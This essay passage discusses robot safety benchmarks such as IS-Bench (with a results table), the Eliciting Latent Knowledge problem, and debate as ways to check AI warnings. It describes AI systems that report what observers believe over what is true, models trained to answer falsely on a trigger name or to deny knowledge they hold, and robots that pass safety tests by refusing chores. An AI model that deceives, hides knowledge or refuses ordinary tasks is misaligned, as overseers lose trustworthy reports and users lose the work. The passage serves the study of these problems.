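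The questions in LabSafety Bench are directly about hazards. Household robots are a closer parallel to the fusion generator, because a person asks for an ordinary chore and the danger appears along the way. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) points out that early safety tests for robots mostly checked whether they would refuse a dangerous order. A robot can pass such a test by stopping, but that leaves an ordinary chore unfinished. In other work, the robot's assigned task is to look for dangers. *HomeSafeBench* (2025), for example, tests robots that inspect homes for risks to residents.

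*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts 388 safety risks into 161 simulated household tasks. A robot told to put an apple on a plate might open the cupboard and find the plate dirty. It passes only if it cleans the plate before putting the apple on it. A check of only the final scene would miss a robot that did these steps in the wrong order. Other risks need attention afterwards, such as a stove that the robot has to turn off after cooking.

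The table gives results for three of the models that controlled the robots. The general reminder was an instruction to consider possible hazards carefully. The other condition required the model to list the risks before planning. The last two columns count only risks that the robot's own actions set off.

| Model and instruction | Task done | Task done safely | Precautions taken beforehand | Risks dealt with afterwards |
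|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, general reminder | 66.5% | 27.3% | 19.4% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, lists risks first | 49.1% | 29.8% | 52.7% | 73.3% |
| InternVL3-38B, general reminder | 57.8% | 23.6% | 16.0% | 78.9% |
| InternVL3-38B, lists risks first | 42.2% | 21.1% | 38.8% | 72.7% |
| InternVL3-8B, general reminder | 44.1% | 19.9% | 21.7% | 64.8% |
| InternVL3-8B, lists risks first | 18.0% | 10.6% | 50.0% | 68.6% |

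Under the general reminder, the models were much better at clearing up a risk than at preventing one. Turning off a stove is a routine step in cooking, but a model has to notice a bottle of oil near the burner to move it away first. Listing the risks more than doubled the precautions each of these models took, so a good part of the problem was that they weren't using knowledge they had. But they also finished fewer tasks, and two of the three completed a smaller share safely. Across all the models in the study, which included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fewer than 40% of tasks ended both successfully and safely.

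Even the more lenient condition mentioned hazards, so these figures don't measure how a robot behaves when nobody mentions safety. It would probably do worse. The dangers were also well known. GPT-4o drafted the safety principles, and people then removed any that were very rare or hard to simulate.

The newest models in both benchmarks date from the first half of 2025, and current ones may do considerably better. *HomeSafe-Bench* (March 2026), a separate test of whether models can spot a robot's unsafe actions, still described safety monitoring for complicated homes as underdeveloped. The coding experiment is better evidence about recent models, because it tested models from 2026 and its ordinary instructions didn't mention security.

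### Getting the machine to report what it knows

Asking about dangers helps only if the answer is truthful. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu studied how to train a machine to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. Latent knowledge here means information that a system has and uses but doesn't state.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery and chooses its actions by predicting what the security camera will show. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and places a photograph of it in front of the camera. People watching the screen see nothing wrong. The system may have worked out that the diamond is gone, because it had to represent the theft to predict the picture.

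The designers want a second component, a reporter, that reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as "is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases where people know the answer. One kind of reporter would put the information in that state into words. Another would answer with what a person watching the screen would believe. Both would do equally well in training, because they would give different answers only when people were mistaken, and people can't provide correct training answers for those cases.

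Errors in the training answers give the reporter that imitates the builder's beliefs a higher score than the truthful one. Suppose the builder answers 10,000 questions about whether the air in various houses is safe, and gets 100 wrong because those houses contain the toxic sealant. The truthful reporter agrees with him 99% of the time and the imitator agrees every time, so training favours the imitator, which will go on reporting that the sealant is safe.

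Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered a series of training methods and found a possible case in which each would fail. A designer could, for example, reward simpler reporters, on the theory that translating the system's knowledge is simpler than imitating a person. But if the system represents the world very differently from people, the translation could be more complicated than the imitation. Requiring a method to work in every conceivable case is a demanding standard, and a method that fails it might still work on real systems.

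Later experiments have had partial success. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen, Belrose and colleagues trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name Bob appeared in the question. They then trained simple probes to read the right answer from the models' internal activity. On a measure of how well true statements can be told from false ones, the best probe recovered 89% of what the models lost when Bob appeared, and 75% on questions harder than those it had learned from. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One of the most effective ways to get the information out was to write the opening words of the model's reply.

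These results suggest that when a model gives a false answer, researchers can often still recover the true one. In both studies, though, the researchers had planted the behaviour and knew the right answers, so they could tell when a method worked. Nobody can check a probe this way for a danger that people don't know about. The general problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu set out remains open.

Debate is another way to check an unfamiliar warning. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. This works only if it is easier to expose a lie than to mislead the judge. *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, an undated essay, questions that assumption for very powerful models. Wentworth thinks debate wouldn't help his lord, who knows too little to follow either side's argument. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan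 and colleagues (2024) had models argue about a story that the judges couldn't read. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine, so they had something to rely on besides the debaters' word. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Published toxicology could give the builder similar evidence, but the lord has nothing comparable about gunpowder.

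### When the machine doesn't know either

None of these methods can retrieve a fact the machine doesn't have. In 1928, a request for the known hazards of CFCs would have returned nothing about ozone, and it wouldn't have led a machine to check where the gas would end up.

A machine that can't tell whether the sealant's gas is toxic can still report that nobody has published a study of people who breathed it for years. The builder can check that claim much more easily than a prediction about lungs. Most new products would get a similar report, so it wouldn't single out the dangerous ones, but it would show him which questions nobody has answered.

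He could also limit how many people are exposed before any harm shows. Suppose the gas takes five years to make anyone visibly ill. If he puts the sealant in ten houses in the first year and doubles the number each year, 310 houses will contain it by the end of the fifth. If he stops at ten and waits, only those ten will. This works even if he never suspects the gas or thinks of lungs. But someone has to keep checking the occupants' health, and he has to give up five years of savings on all the other houses, even though the sealant will most likely turn out to be harmless.
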